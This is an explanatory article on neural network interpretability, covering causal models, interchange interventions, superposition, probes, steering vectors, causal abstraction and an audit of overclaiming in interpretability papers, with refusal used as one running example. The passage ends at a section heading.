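# High-level causal models and learned representations in interpreting the behaviour of neural networks

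## Explaining behaviour through variables between input and output

In neural network interpretability research, a high-level causal model is a small set of meaningful variables, joined by rules, that a researcher proposes to explain a network's behaviour. A learned representation is a few numbers that a separately trained function computes from the network's internal state. People often give the variables and the numbers the same names ("gender", "harmfulness"), and much of the field's work is finding out when the two correspond.

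A language model computes a probability for each possible next word of a text through many layers of arithmetic. Anyone who has the model's weights can inspect every intermediate number in this computation. These numbers are the model's activations, written g(x) for an input text x, and each one belongs to a neuron. But as a post from the Stanford AI Lab points out, a full trace of the arithmetic does not answer the questions people have about a model, such as whether it treats all groups fairly. To answer those questions, they need an explanation that is faithful to the arithmetic but is stated in terms of concepts like gender and occupation.

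### The income example

In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues consider a language model that is given a short biography and asked whether the person earns a six-figure salary. Suppose the model gives "yes" a high probability for lawyers and doctors and a low one for painters and teachers, whatever the person's gender. For occupations in the middle, such as accountants and lecturers, it gives "yes" a higher probability when the biography describes a man.

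The probability of "yes" can take any value between 0 and 1, and nobody needs an explanation of every decimal. Goyal and colleagues therefore sort outputs into behaviour classes, coarse categories written c. Here there are four:

| Occupation | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| High income | class 1 | class 1 |
| Middle income | class 2 | class 3 |
| Low income | class 4 | class 4 |

A domain expert can define the classes by hand, or an algorithm can form them by clustering the model's output probabilities. In a study of refusals, one class might contain every answer like "I am sorry" or "I cannot". Merging classes 2 and 3 removes gender from the explanation, even though the network has not changed.

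The example is hypothetical and isn't evidence that any particular language model judges incomes this way. To experiment with it, Goyal and colleagues took 20,000 real biographies from BiasBios, a dataset with gender labels, and divided the occupations into three levels by men's median salary in US Department of Labor statistics. They then simulated the yes-or-no behaviour from those two factors. The case is therefore artificial, but the correct explanation is known, which is almost never true of a real network.

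### A causal model and interventions on it

The table becomes a structural causal model once somebody says what causes what. In the definition that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use, such a model has input, intermediate and output variables. Each variable has a set of possible values and a mechanism, a function that computes its value from the variables that directly cause it. For the income example:

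- O, the occupation level, takes the value high, middle or low, depending on the biography x.
- G, the gender, takes the value man or woman, depending on the biography x.
- C, the behaviour class, equals f(O, G), where f is the table above.

We call this high-level model M, so that c = M(x). M is a stronger hypothesis than the table. A list pairing each biography with its class would reproduce the behaviour just as well, but M also specifies that the answer is produced through two quantities, and that changing either of them would change the answer in a definite way.

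An intervention makes that second claim precise. It sets a variable to a chosen value, ignores the mechanism that would normally determine it, and computes everything downstream as usual. Let x be the biography of a woman who is an accountant, so that M(x) is class 3. Setting G to "man", written M_{G ← man}(x), gives class 2. For a woman who is a lawyer, the same intervention leaves the answer at class 1. The biography stays the same in both cases. Editing the text would be less precise, since replacing "she" with "he" throughout might alter other things that the network picks up from the wording.

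An interchange intervention takes a variable's new value from a second input. If the base is the woman accountant and the source is a man who paints for a living, we run M on the source, record that G is "man", then run M on the base with G set to "man". The result is class 2, a middle-income man, whereas the two biographies on their own give classes 3 and 4. Swapping the occupation level instead gives class 4.

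Goyal and colleagues define this operation only on the high-level model, but researchers can also apply it to a network, and many call this activation patching. They run the network on the source input and record the activations at some location. Then they run it on the base input, replace the activations at that location with the recorded ones, and let the calculation finish. They don't need to know beforehand which number stands for "man", because the source run supplies it.

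The Stanford AI Lab post uses a network that adds three numbers to illustrate the comparison. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S1, and then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5 this hypothesis gives S1 = 4 and a total of 9; on 4, 5, 6 it gives S1 = 9 and a total of 15. If the second S1 replaces the first in the first calculation, the total becomes 9 + 5 = 14. To test the hypothesis, a researcher can pick a neuron that might hold S1 and make the same swap in the network. If the network also outputs 14, that is some evidence for the hypothesis and for that neuron's role in it. A single match proves little, and the formal definition of implementation requires agreement across inputs and interventions.

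### Mediation

The biography x affects the behaviour through the mediating variables O and G, together written z. Goyal and colleagues assume that the behaviour class c is independent of x given z, or c ⊥ x | z. Once z is known, the rest of the biography adds no information about c. For example, the biographies of a woman accountant who plays the cello and another who grew up in Ohio are both in class 3.

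If the network also gave more weight to people with degrees from famous universities, the class would vary among women accountants and this condition would fail, which would show that z is missing a variable. The condition holds trivially if z is the entire biography. A z is explanatory when it has few variables, the variables are meaningful, and the condition still holds.

Explaining an effect through intermediate variables predates language models. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, trace the formal study of mediation to Robins and Greenland in 1992. They illustrate it with an old agricultural question about whether soil fumigants, which raise oat yields, do so by killing eelworms. Mediation analysis splits the total effect into an indirect and a direct effect. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome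 when only the mediator (the number of eelworms) changes to the value it would have under treatment. The direct effect is the change when the treatment is applied but the mediator keeps the value it would have without treatment. Nobody can observe these combinations in a field or a clinic, so the estimates rest on strong assumptions about unmeasured causes.

In a neural network, the experimenter can create the mixed state. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to language models in a study of gender bias in GPT-2. In their example, "he" has a probability of about 3.1% after "The nurse said that" and "she" has 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is 13.1, more than ninety times as high. To find the indirect effect of one component, they left "nurse" in the sentence and gave that component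 the value it takes for "man", which is an interchange intervention. In a related test on pronouns, they intervened on attention heads, the components that move information between words, and found that changing 10 of the 144 heads in the small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them.

The term "mediator" can mislead because Vig and colleagues use it for a part of the network, such as a neuron or an attention head, while Goyal and colleagues use it for a concept, such as gender. An attention head can carry much of the effect of gender on an answer without being a variable for gender, because it may carry other things too. The direct effect links the two uses. If z is complete, changing the biography while holding all of z fixed has no effect on the behaviour class.

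### Why a single neuron is seldom the variable

A researcher could start by looking for a single neuron that represents gender. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that neurons are appealing because they are fine-grained, already part of the network, and easy to test one after another. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Setting that neuron to a new value would not be an intervention on any one of the four alone.

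The converse problem is that one concept can be spread over several neurons. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero, and it gets all four cases right. To test whether h₁ holds the first input, we can use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replace the base's h₁ with the source's. If h₁ holds the first input, this should have the same effect as changing the input to (1, 1), and the network should output "true". But h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, and 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false" and the hypothesis fails. If we rotate the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20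 degrees, each new coordinate equals one input exactly, and the swap works. The network therefore represents the first input along a direction that runs across both neurons.

In some parts of a network, nothing in training discourages such arrangements. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one can multiply word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) by any invertible matrix, undo the transformation in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but uses different coordinates. No single coordinate is therefore special there. In layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, training somewhat favours features that line up with neurons. But when there are more features than neurons, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes, the pigeonhole principle rules out a separate neuron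 for each feature.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, where each feature was absent four times in five, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. They call storing more features than dimensions superposition. Superposition causes some interference because each stored feature partly overlaps with its neighbours, but the interference stays low because rare features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how far their toy results generalise, so large language models may not follow the same geometry.

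Lack of space cannot fully explain polysemantic neurons, however, because Bricken and colleagues found them even in models trained to have no superposition. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common situations each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron predicts better.

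Individual neurons can still be useful for explaining behaviour. The strongest recent evidence for this comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. When all but about 200 neurons of the same type were held at their average values, the model kept almost all of its preference for the right verb form. The paper also tests 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of them, scaling a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

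An individual neuron can have a large and intelligible effect without being the high-level variable. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues' automatic search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups, more than the individual neurons, had recognisable roles, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Testing every possible group is infeasible because a layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹⁵⁴ subsets, and the direction that represents the variable may not line up with any of them.

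### Model, variable, vehicle, encoder, output

This is why many researchers train a second function to translate activations into more useful coordinates, which brings the number of objects involved to five.

| Object | Symbol | In the income example |
|---|---|---|
| High-level model | M | Occupation level and gender jointly determine one of four classes |
| Mediating variable | z | Gender, with the values man and woman (or occupation level) |
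| Vehicle | none | Whatever in the activations carries gender: a neuron, a group, a direction across many |
| Encoder | τ | A trained function that turns the activations into two numbers |
| Learned representation | ẑ = τ(g(x)) | The two numbers it returns for a particular biography |

M and z belong to a hypothesis about the network, while the vehicle, if there is one, is in the network. The encoder and its output, ẑ, are added from outside. Training an encoder does not by itself make ẑ equal to z, whether M is known or the encoder is trained without it, as Goyal and colleagues propose. For example, two numbers could predict all four behaviour classes perfectly even if each blended gender with occupation and neither represented gender alone.

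## How a high-level model differs from a learned representation

The income model M can be false because it specifies the variables, the values they take and how they produce the answer. If a researcher changes everything that carries gender in a network and the network's answer about an accountant stays the same, M is wrong about that network.

The two numbers that an encoder returns can't be wrong in that way. They are coordinates that come out of a training objective. Consider a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. In the version that Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe, training adjusts the encoder τ and a decoder d to minimise

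‖g(x) − d(τ(g(x)))‖² + λ‖τ(g(x))‖₁

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. Neither term refers to gender, income or even the network's output. A low total means that the encoder has found a compact description of the activations. That description becomes a hypothesis about behaviour only when someone specifies what a feature stands for and how the network uses the information it captures.

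It can be hard to tell what a feature represents because the examples used to test it may fit more than one label. If a feature is active on honest statements and inactive on dishonest ones, but the honest statements are also more formal, the label "formality" fits as well as "honesty". Joshi and colleagues conclude that a label applies to a feature together with the examples used to test it.

M, by contrast, specifies what its variables mean but not where in a network to find them. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) therefore treats proposing a high-level model and localising its variables as separate steps. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), researchers also first hypothesise a model and a place for each variable, then check whether interventions there have the effects the model predicts. They are testing for causal abstraction,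 a relation the next section defines.

### A formula that fits only the behaviour

The network that adds three numbers might start by adding the first two, as in the earlier hypothesis, or the last two. Both methods give the same total for every input, so the network's outputs alone can't show which one it uses, but an interchange intervention can. When the intermediate sum from 4, 5, 6 replaces the one from 1, 3, 5, a network that starts with the first two numbers outputs 9 + 5 = 14, as before, while one that starts with the last two outputs 1 + 11 = 12.

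*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compared high-level models of GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "X+Y+Z=". The model that adds X and Y first predicted the effects of interventions better than the one that adds Y and Z first. According to the paper, this is likely because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it has access to X but not Z when it processes Y.

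A formula can also fit perfectly when the network stores no value for one of its variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike in this respect: either both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm is:

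- B₁ is 1 if the first pair match, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if the second pair match, and 0 otherwise.
- C, the answer, is 1 if B₁ = B₂.

They compare it with a circuit that gives the same answers differently:

- D₁ is 1 if the first pair match, and 0 otherwise.
- D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit works out from all four pictures in one step.
- C is a copy of D₂.

No variable in this second circuit records whether the second pair match. Interventions on the first pair also have different effects in the algorithm and the circuit. When all four pictures are the same, setting B₁ to 0 in the algorithm changes the answer from 1 to 0, but setting D₁ to 0 in the circuit changes nothing, because D₂ doesn't depend on it. The algorithm therefore correctly describes the circuit's output but, as far as ordinary interventions go, not how the circuit computes it. Geiger and colleagues point out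 that one can still imitate setting B₁ by also rewriting the function that computes D₂. Whether such an elaborate operation should count depends on how implementation is defined.

The extreme case is a look-up table, which stores an answer for every input. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) notes that a table can reproduce any finite function, so a network could in principle behave as if it followed an algorithm when it had only memorised answers. One test is to try inputs outside the table, since a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. Yetman applies this test to Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its developers retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, then tested it on ordinary games, and 99.98% of its moves were legal. This result makes pure memorisation very unlikely,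 but it doesn't show which variables the network computes instead.

Finding a formula that describes a network's behaviour is a separate task from finding the formula's variables in the network's activations. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses a surrogate model to describe how language models compare quantities, then tests by intervention whether the surrogate's variables are present in the activations and affect the output.

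### A concept that a probe can predict but the network does not use

Conversely, an observer can tell with certainty from D₁ whether the first pair match, but the circuit does not use D₁.

The usual tool for finding such information in a real network is a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the standard procedure, in which a researcher runs a network on many inputs, collects the activations at some layer, and trains a second, simple classifier to predict a property from them. A linear probe does this with one weighted sum of the activations for each label. A high score shows that a linear classifier can extract the property from the layer, but not what later layers do with it.

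A high score can reflect what the probe learned more than what the network learned. If "river" is always a noun in the data, a probe can memorise the label for that word. Researchers therefore train another probe on a control task, in which every word type has a random label, and subtract its score from the first probe's. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference, called selectivity, to measure how decodable a concept is.

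Joshi and colleagues describe a well-known case in which probes detect a concept that the model seems not to use. Linear probes predict parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, with more than 97% accuracy. But when Elazar and colleagues removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT's ability to predict words hardly changed. The experiment shows that the probes' accuracy was not evidence that BERT used parts of speech, though BERT might still use that information in some form that the removal missed.

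At 19 points in the training of two Pythia models, Wang and colleagues compared the decodability of 12 linguistic concepts with the sensitivity of the next-word loss to them. They measured sensitivity as the share of the loss's total sensitivity that fell within the directions a probe had found, again relative to a control task. The first clear peak in sensitivity came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. For parts of speech in the larger model, sensitivity peaked and then fell, whereas probe scores usually kept rising throughout training. This measure uses gradients, which capture the effects of very small changes, so a fall doesn't show that the network has stopped using a concept. But a probe's learning curve clearly doesn't measure how much the concept matters to the network.

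### A direction that steers behaviour without being the variable

A steering vector is a direction v that a researcher adds to a network's activations, at some strength α, to shift the output in a chosen way. When this works, it shows that adding v can control the output, but it does not establish that v is the network's own variable for the concept.

In the income example, suppose that adding a vector moves the woman accountant from class 3 to class 2, as setting G to "man" does in M. The vector might be a direction for gender, or it might make "yes" more likely for anybody. Setting G to "man" leaves painters in class 4, so the researcher can check by adding the same vector to the painters' activations. If "yes" becomes more likely for them too, the vector controls the answer but isn't the gender variable. Joshi and colleagues list further possibilities: the vector may blend several concepts,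 other vectors may work equally well, and the effect may come from a shortcut that plays no part in the network's normal computation.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, worked out what the effect of a steering vector depends on. They measured how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of words associated with it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small push, the change in that probability is approximately a product of three factors:

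σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here Jv is the change the push causes in the output scores of all words, and r is a list with 1 for each of the concept's words and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability.

Shafran and Geva call the factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is high if movement along v affects the output at all. Responsiveness is highest when the concept's words have some probability but are not close to certain. Alignment is high if the scores that rise belong to the concept's words rather than to unrelated ones. In tests on 50 concepts in four families of language models, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that a vector for a concept suppressed the concept.

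All three factors vary with the text the model is processing. As long as the output remained fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of words that were already most likely, and random directions showed the same pattern. Whether a push succeeds therefore depends partly on the context, and a failure may mean only that the context made words for the concept unlikely.

The best direction for detecting a concept is evidently not the best one for producing it. In the same experiments, Shafran and Geva restricted linear probes to directions that affect the output. Median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. This doesn't show that the improved directions are the network's own variables, because the method selects them for their influence on the output.

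### One model, different vehicles

The pairs task also shows that a single high-level model can be true of two networks whose internals have little in common. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network with hand-set weights, in which two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁) from the first pair of inputs. Both neurons are zero if the inputs match, and exactly one is positive if they differ. B₁ is therefore 1 when the two neurons are equal, and this pair of neurons is its vehicle.

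A network that learned the task by ordinary training implements the same algorithm, but the researchers who studied it found no groups of neurons that behaved like B₁ and B₂. They found the variables after rotating the activations of a hidden layer, much as in the 20-degree example. The failed search was evidence that groups of neurons did not represent the variables, but it was not evidence against the algorithm.

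An encoder, by contrast, is specific to one network. A function that checks whether two particular neurons are equal recovers B₁ from the hand-built network, but there is no reason to expect it to recover anything meaningful from the trained one. Two research groups with quite different learned representations may therefore be giving the same explanation.

### When a vehicle represents a property

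In machine learning, people often call any intermediate activation a "representation". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that explanations of behaviour usually need a stronger sense of the word. In one of Harding's invented examples, GPT-3 reads "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and interprets "she" as the patient. When "she" is replaced with "he", it interprets the pronoun as the doctor. One possible explanation is that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male, and that claim should be testable.

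Harding proposes three conditions for a vehicle R to represent a property P in a task, and Geiger and colleagues adopt them:

- Information: R carries information about P.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it must be possible for R to misrepresent P.

Yetman states the information condition in terms of mutual information, I(R, P) = H(P) − H(P | R), where H is entropy, the average uncertainty about a value. The condition is easy to meet, because it holds if knowing R reduces uncertainty about P at all. In Yetman's example, a street map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but nobody would say that it represents ink. Probes test this condition, because training one amounts to estimating the mutual information between activations and a property.

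The use condition rules out both the ink and D₁. Testing whether the condition holds requires an intervention. In Harding's version, the experimenter removes the information in the form that later layers decode, leaves the activations otherwise unchanged, and checks whether performance gets worse.

The misrepresentation condition exists because researchers want to explain a network's mistakes as well as its successes. For Harding, a vehicle misrepresents an input when it leads the rest of the network to process the input as though it had a label that it doesn't have. In another of Harding's invented cases, BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation needs an internal state that is about the part of speech and has it wrong. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's influential view of information, a vehicle could never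 be wrong, because, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so.

B₂ meets all three conditions. It matches the facts about the second pair whenever the algorithm runs normally, the algorithm's answer depends on it, and it can be wrong. If both faces are smiling and someone sets B₂ to 0, the algorithm continues as if the expressions differed. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the vehicle in a network inherits this content from the variable whose causal role it plays.

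A learned representation ẑ can meet the information condition, but it can't meet the use condition as it stands, because no later layer of the network receives the encoder's output. So the claim that a sparse autoencoder's feature represents honesty can only be true of whatever the feature responds to in the activations.

Yetman disputes that a representation must be able to misrepresent. In Yetman's account, R represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and R plays a causal role in that behaviour. Whether a representation is correct doesn't by itself explain whether the behaviour succeeds. Someone who always holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that shows only the highways correctly.

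Those examples show that error and failure don't always occur together. They don't show that a vehicle could represent something without being able to be wrong, since the highway map itself contains errors. Harding also claims only that misrepresentation typically makes performance worse. A more practical disagreement is about scope. Harding ties representation to a particular task, while Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should help to explain journeys between any two points in the city. Showing that a network uses gender when judging incomes doesn't show that it uses the same vehicle when resolving pronouns.

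### The puzzle about error

Misrepresentation creates a difficulty for high-level models. Suppose a network solves the pairs task correctly except when the second pair is a faint smile and a neutral face. For that pair, it enters the state it normally enters when two faces match, and gives the wrong answer. The natural description is that the network runs the algorithm above and has misrepresented these faces as matching.

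But we can write down another model, M′, that differs from the algorithm only in that its variable B₂′ is 1 if the faces match *or* if they are this particular pair. M′ fits everything the network does, including the mistake, and Geiger and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, the network implements M′. Yet under M′ nothing went wrong inside the network, because B₂′ took the value it should have. We could add a similar clause for any other mistake, so if we always interpret a network by its best-fitting model, no network ever misrepresents anything.

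Geiger and colleagues give two reasons why the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation. First, the network may be part of a larger system that treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, so the algorithm describes the behaviour that these corrections move the network towards. Second, the algorithm may predict more. Suppose a child who has mastered the task with shapes and faces now sees arrows pointing up or down in place of the faces. The algorithm implies what the child should answer, but the extra clause about a faint smile doesn't apply to arrows.

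Harding's framework offers another standard, because it defines a task by its inputs and a measure of how good each output is, and gives every input a true label. The two faces differ whatever model anyone fits to the network, so the answer was wrong. But the framework doesn't determine whether the vehicle represented "these faces match" or "these faces match, or they are that odd pair", so it can't resolve the puzzle by itself. For language models, Harding notes, even the choice of task is unclear, because they are trained in several stages with different objectives.

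Whether to build exceptions into the causal model depends on how regular they are. If the network treats *every* faint smile as neutral, it makes more sense to say that it distinguishes fewer expressions than we do. The study of addition in GPT-2 small found exceptions of this regular kind. In many of the middle layers, the network represented different quantities for different inputs, so the paper combined several causal models and let the input determine which one applies. Combining models seems right when misfits are frequent and predictable, but for an isolated misfit, the simple algorithm plus an error is probably the more useful account. We can't draw the line between these cases by fit alone, because the model with exceptions built in always fits at least as well.

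### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to work out which claims an experiment can support. The scheme has three levels, or rungs, and evidence from a lower rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Their running example is refusal.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the layer has any part in refusing |
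| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal on the prompts tested | Whether this is *the* mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For a prompt that did get a harmful answer, what change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

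If y is the output and h is the activations at the layer, the associational question is whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). The interventional question is whether p(y | do(h := h̃)) differs from p(y), where "do" marks an intervention that sets h to the value h̃. The answers can differ when, for example, an earlier layer encodes that a prompt mentions weapons, and this affects both h and the refusal by separate routes. Then h predicts refusal, but changing h has no effect on refusal.

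A probe gives evidence about association, the first rung of Pearl's causal ladder, and steering and activation patching give evidence about intervention, the second. Successful patching shows that changing a component is sufficient to change the behaviour. It doesn't show that the component is necessary or that it is the only mechanism, because other components might have the same effect.

The counterfactual question is what output one prompt x₀ would have produced under a change that did not occur, written y_{h←h̃}(x₀). Pearl answers it in three steps: infer the background circumstances from what happened, make the change, and work out the result with those circumstances held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary patching makes the change but lacks the structural model needed for the other two steps.

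This objection seems too strict for a network's raw activations. Once the prompt, the weights and any random choices are fixed, no hidden circumstances remain, so rerunning the prompt with different activations shows what the network would have done in that run. The objection is stronger for concepts. To ask whether the network would have refused if it had judged this prompt harmful, we need a high-level model to specify which of its other judgements stay the same.

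### An audit of published claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot audit of 50 papers about the internals of models, published between 2021 and 2026, to see how well researchers' wording matches their evidence. For each of 186 claims, they recorded the method's rung on the causal ladder and the rung its wording suggests. They counted "is decodable from" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. The gap is the number of rungs by which the wording exceeds the method, so a paper that trains a probe and reports that the model "encodes" a concept has a gap of two.

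The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the work under human oversight. It read the papers, extracted the claims and assigned the rungs, using a codebook and five worked examples. Checking 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections in 16% of them, mostly to the claim's recorded location in the paper.

One claim had no method to score. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval 44% to 63%) had wording that a reader could take to be stronger than the evidence. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two for 23. The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the pattern. The rate was higher on average in papers on circuit discovery (64%) than in applied papers (35%).

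These figures measure how someone might read the wording, and Joshi and colleagues stress that they are not evidence that the findings are unreliable. The coding ignores hedges, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes". It also treats "the circuit" as a claim that there is only one, though the authors might mean only the one they found. After reclassifying 12 claims whose gap depended only on these conventions, Joshi and colleagues got a rate of 47.0%. It is fair to summarize the rate as "about half", but not as "most".

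Agreement between annotators was weak. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, classified all the claims with the same instructions. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.66 for the rung of the method. For the rung of the wording it was 0.56, below the threshold of 0.6 set in advance, and for how confident to be it was 0.11, close to chance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 found a gap in 41.9% of claims, compared with 53.5% the first time. The confidence interval accounts only for which papers were sampled, so it understates the real uncertainty.

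The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes", one of the most important words. Its codebook puts the word on the counterfactual rung, but its checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. If someone trains a probe on BERT and reports that BERT encodes parts of speech, the evidence is strong enough for that claim under the checklist but two rungs too weak under the codebook.

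## What it takes for a network to implement a high-level model

Interpretability researchers have an exact definition of what it means for a network to implement a high-level model, though they have no agreed definition of "encodes". The relation, called causal abstraction, holds when interventions on the high-level model and the matching interventions on the network have matching effects.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with a gas, which has about 10²² particles per litre. One could predict the effect of heating it by working out the new motion of every particle and then computing the temperature and pressure, or by reasoning about temperature and pressure directly. If both methods always give the same answer, the two descriptions are consistent causal models of the same system. In a network, the activations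 correspond to the particles, and variables like gender and occupation correspond to temperature and pressure.

### Two maps and a condition

To compare a network N with a high-level model M, we need two translations. The state map, α, turns a complete state of the network (every activation in a run) into a complete state of M (a value for every variable). Many papers write τ for this map, but here τ is the encoder. The intervention map, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on M. If Run(N_i) is the state the network reaches under an intervention i, then M is an exact transformation of N when

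α(Run(N_i)) = Run(M_{ω(i)})

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it finish and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, carry it out on M and run M. In the income example, i might overwrite whatever carries gender in the activations for the woman accountant, and ω(i) would be G ← man. The two sides agree if the network's answer then falls in class 2. Doing nothing counts as an intervention too, so M must also match the network's ordinary runs.

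Rubenstein and colleagues require ω to be surjective and to preserve order. Surjective means that every intervention M allows is the translation of at least one intervention on the network. Otherwise M would make predictions about interventions that nobody could carry out. Preserving order means that if one intervention is part of another, its translation is part of the other's translation. For example, in a room with two light bulbs, removing the first bulb is part of removing both, so the same must hold for their translations. Several interventions on the network may share a translation, and they usually will if M is simpler than N.

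Their example of a failure is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Some experiments found that raising it made heart disease more common, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues explain the conflict by the two kinds of cholesterol that make up the total, LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL by the same amount translate into the same intervention on total cholesterol. The right-hand side of the condition is then the same for both diets, but the left-hand side differs, so no choice of mechanism for heart disease can make the model satisfy the condition. An interpretability researcher who added up the activity of gender neurons and occupation neurons and called the sum "status" would run into the same problem.

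### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Exact transformation turned out to be a loose standard, which Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern call "arguably too flexible" in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019). One reason, explained in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), is that the original condition compares probability distributions and not individual cases. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin, and a switch makes it turn the coin over afterwards. The switch changes the result of every toss, but heads still comes up half the time, so a high-level model in which the switch has no effect on the coin satisfies the condition. The condition also gets weaker when fewer interventions are permitted, because the equation has to hold in fewer cases.

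In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition in stages. They made α determine the intervention map ω, so nobody can choose a convenient ω separately. They also dropped probabilities and required the two models to agree case by case. In addition, α must reach every state of M, a requirement that, as *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes, Rubenstein and colleagues had not imposed. A "strong" abstraction must also allow every intervention on M's variables, although Beckers and Halpern accept that this is too strict for some applications.

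Their most concrete notion is constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable gets its own group of low-level variables. For a neural network, it works as follows:

1. Divide the neurons into groups that don't overlap, one for each variable of M, and put any neurons that M ignores into a leftover group.
2. For each variable X, choose a map α_X from the activations of its group to the values of X.
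3. Combine these maps into α. They also fix ω, because setting the whole group for X to the activations v translates into setting X to α_X(v).
4. Check that the condition for an exact transformation holds.

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is also constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive, so the requirement of separate groups is not redundant.

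*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied this definition to neural networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) generalised it by letting the maps α_X be partial (undefined for some activations) and by allowing a change of coordinates before the grouping.

### The equality network, worked by hand

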